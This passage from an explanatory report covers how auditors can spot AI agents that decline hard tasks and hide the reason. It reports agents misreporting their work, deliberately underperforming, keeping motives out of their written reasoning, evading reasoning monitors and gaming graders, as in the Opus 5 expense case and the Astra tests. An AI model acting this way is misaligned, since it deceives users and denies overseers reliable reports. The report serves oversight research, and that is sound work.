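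A copy of the live system can also mislead for reasons unrelated to the agent's awareness of the audit. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would misuse its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000, and they attribute most of the error to differences between the copy and the live system.

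**Delayed scoring.** The operator can have tasks graded weeks after they are finished, so that nothing in the agent's surroundings during a task refers to grading. But customers may then use a skimming agent for months before anyone notices, and the vendor may have replaced the model by then. If developers later train a new version on the delayed scores, that version can still learn what the auditor rewards.

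### Whether written reasoning explains a decline

Many models write out a chain of thought before they act, which is useful evidence when it includes the real reason an agent declined a task. For example, an auditor has a strong lead if an agent writes that a task will probably fail and hurt its record, then tells the user that it lacks permission.

Monitors that read this reasoning generally detect misconduct much better than monitors that see only actions. OpenAI notes that it is often impossible to tell deliberate underperformance from a lack of ability by looking at actions alone. But the same system card reports that Astra's reasoning reveals less than its predecessor's.

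The decline is partly due to Astra writing less reasoning, and sometimes almost none. In a few of OpenAI's tests, the problem remained even when the reasoning was long. For example, the researchers changed something in the request that shifted Astra's answers, and Astra justified those answers on grounds that seemed independent of the change, without mentioning it. An agent could similarly turn down a request because it is hard and give a different, plausible reason.

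Astra is also much better at following instructions about how to write its reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the chain of thought was about 1,000 tokens long, Astra followed such instructions in 60.9% of cases, while GPT-5.5 did so in only 1.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%. OpenAI stresses that its evidence of Astra evading monitors comes largely from tests in which the model was told to do so, and that Astra broke fewer safety restrictions than Sol overall. However, Astra's reasoning also revealed less in tests without such instructions.

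In one case Anthropic found, an early version of Opus 5 seemed to have a motive it never wrote down. The model was auditing expenses and noticed that two rules would count one receipt twice. It wrote in its reasoning that it would include both charges and mention the overlap. A tool that translates internal activity into words produced phrases such as "the grader likely won't care," although the request didn't mention a grader. The final report gave the double-counted total without a note. The tool's translations may be inaccurate, but an auditor who read only the written reasoning would have expected the note.

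AISI measured how often models' reasoning and output disagreed when they had to continue a record in which they had already begun to undermine safety research. The rate was 1.6% for Opus 5 and 15.6% for Mythos 5, so written reasoning may be a much better guide to one model's behavior than to another's, even when both come from the same developer. Training can also make written reasoning a worse guide. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several possible causes, including pressure from monitors and graders that accidentally see the reasoning.

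An auditor can use written reasoning to find suspicious declines, but shouldn't clear an agent because its reasoning shows no sign of avoiding difficult tasks. If the reasoning reveals the motive in 10% of the declines that difficulty prompted, a sample of 20 such declines has a 12% chance of containing no evidence of it. If the reasoning never reveals the motive, a larger sample won't help.
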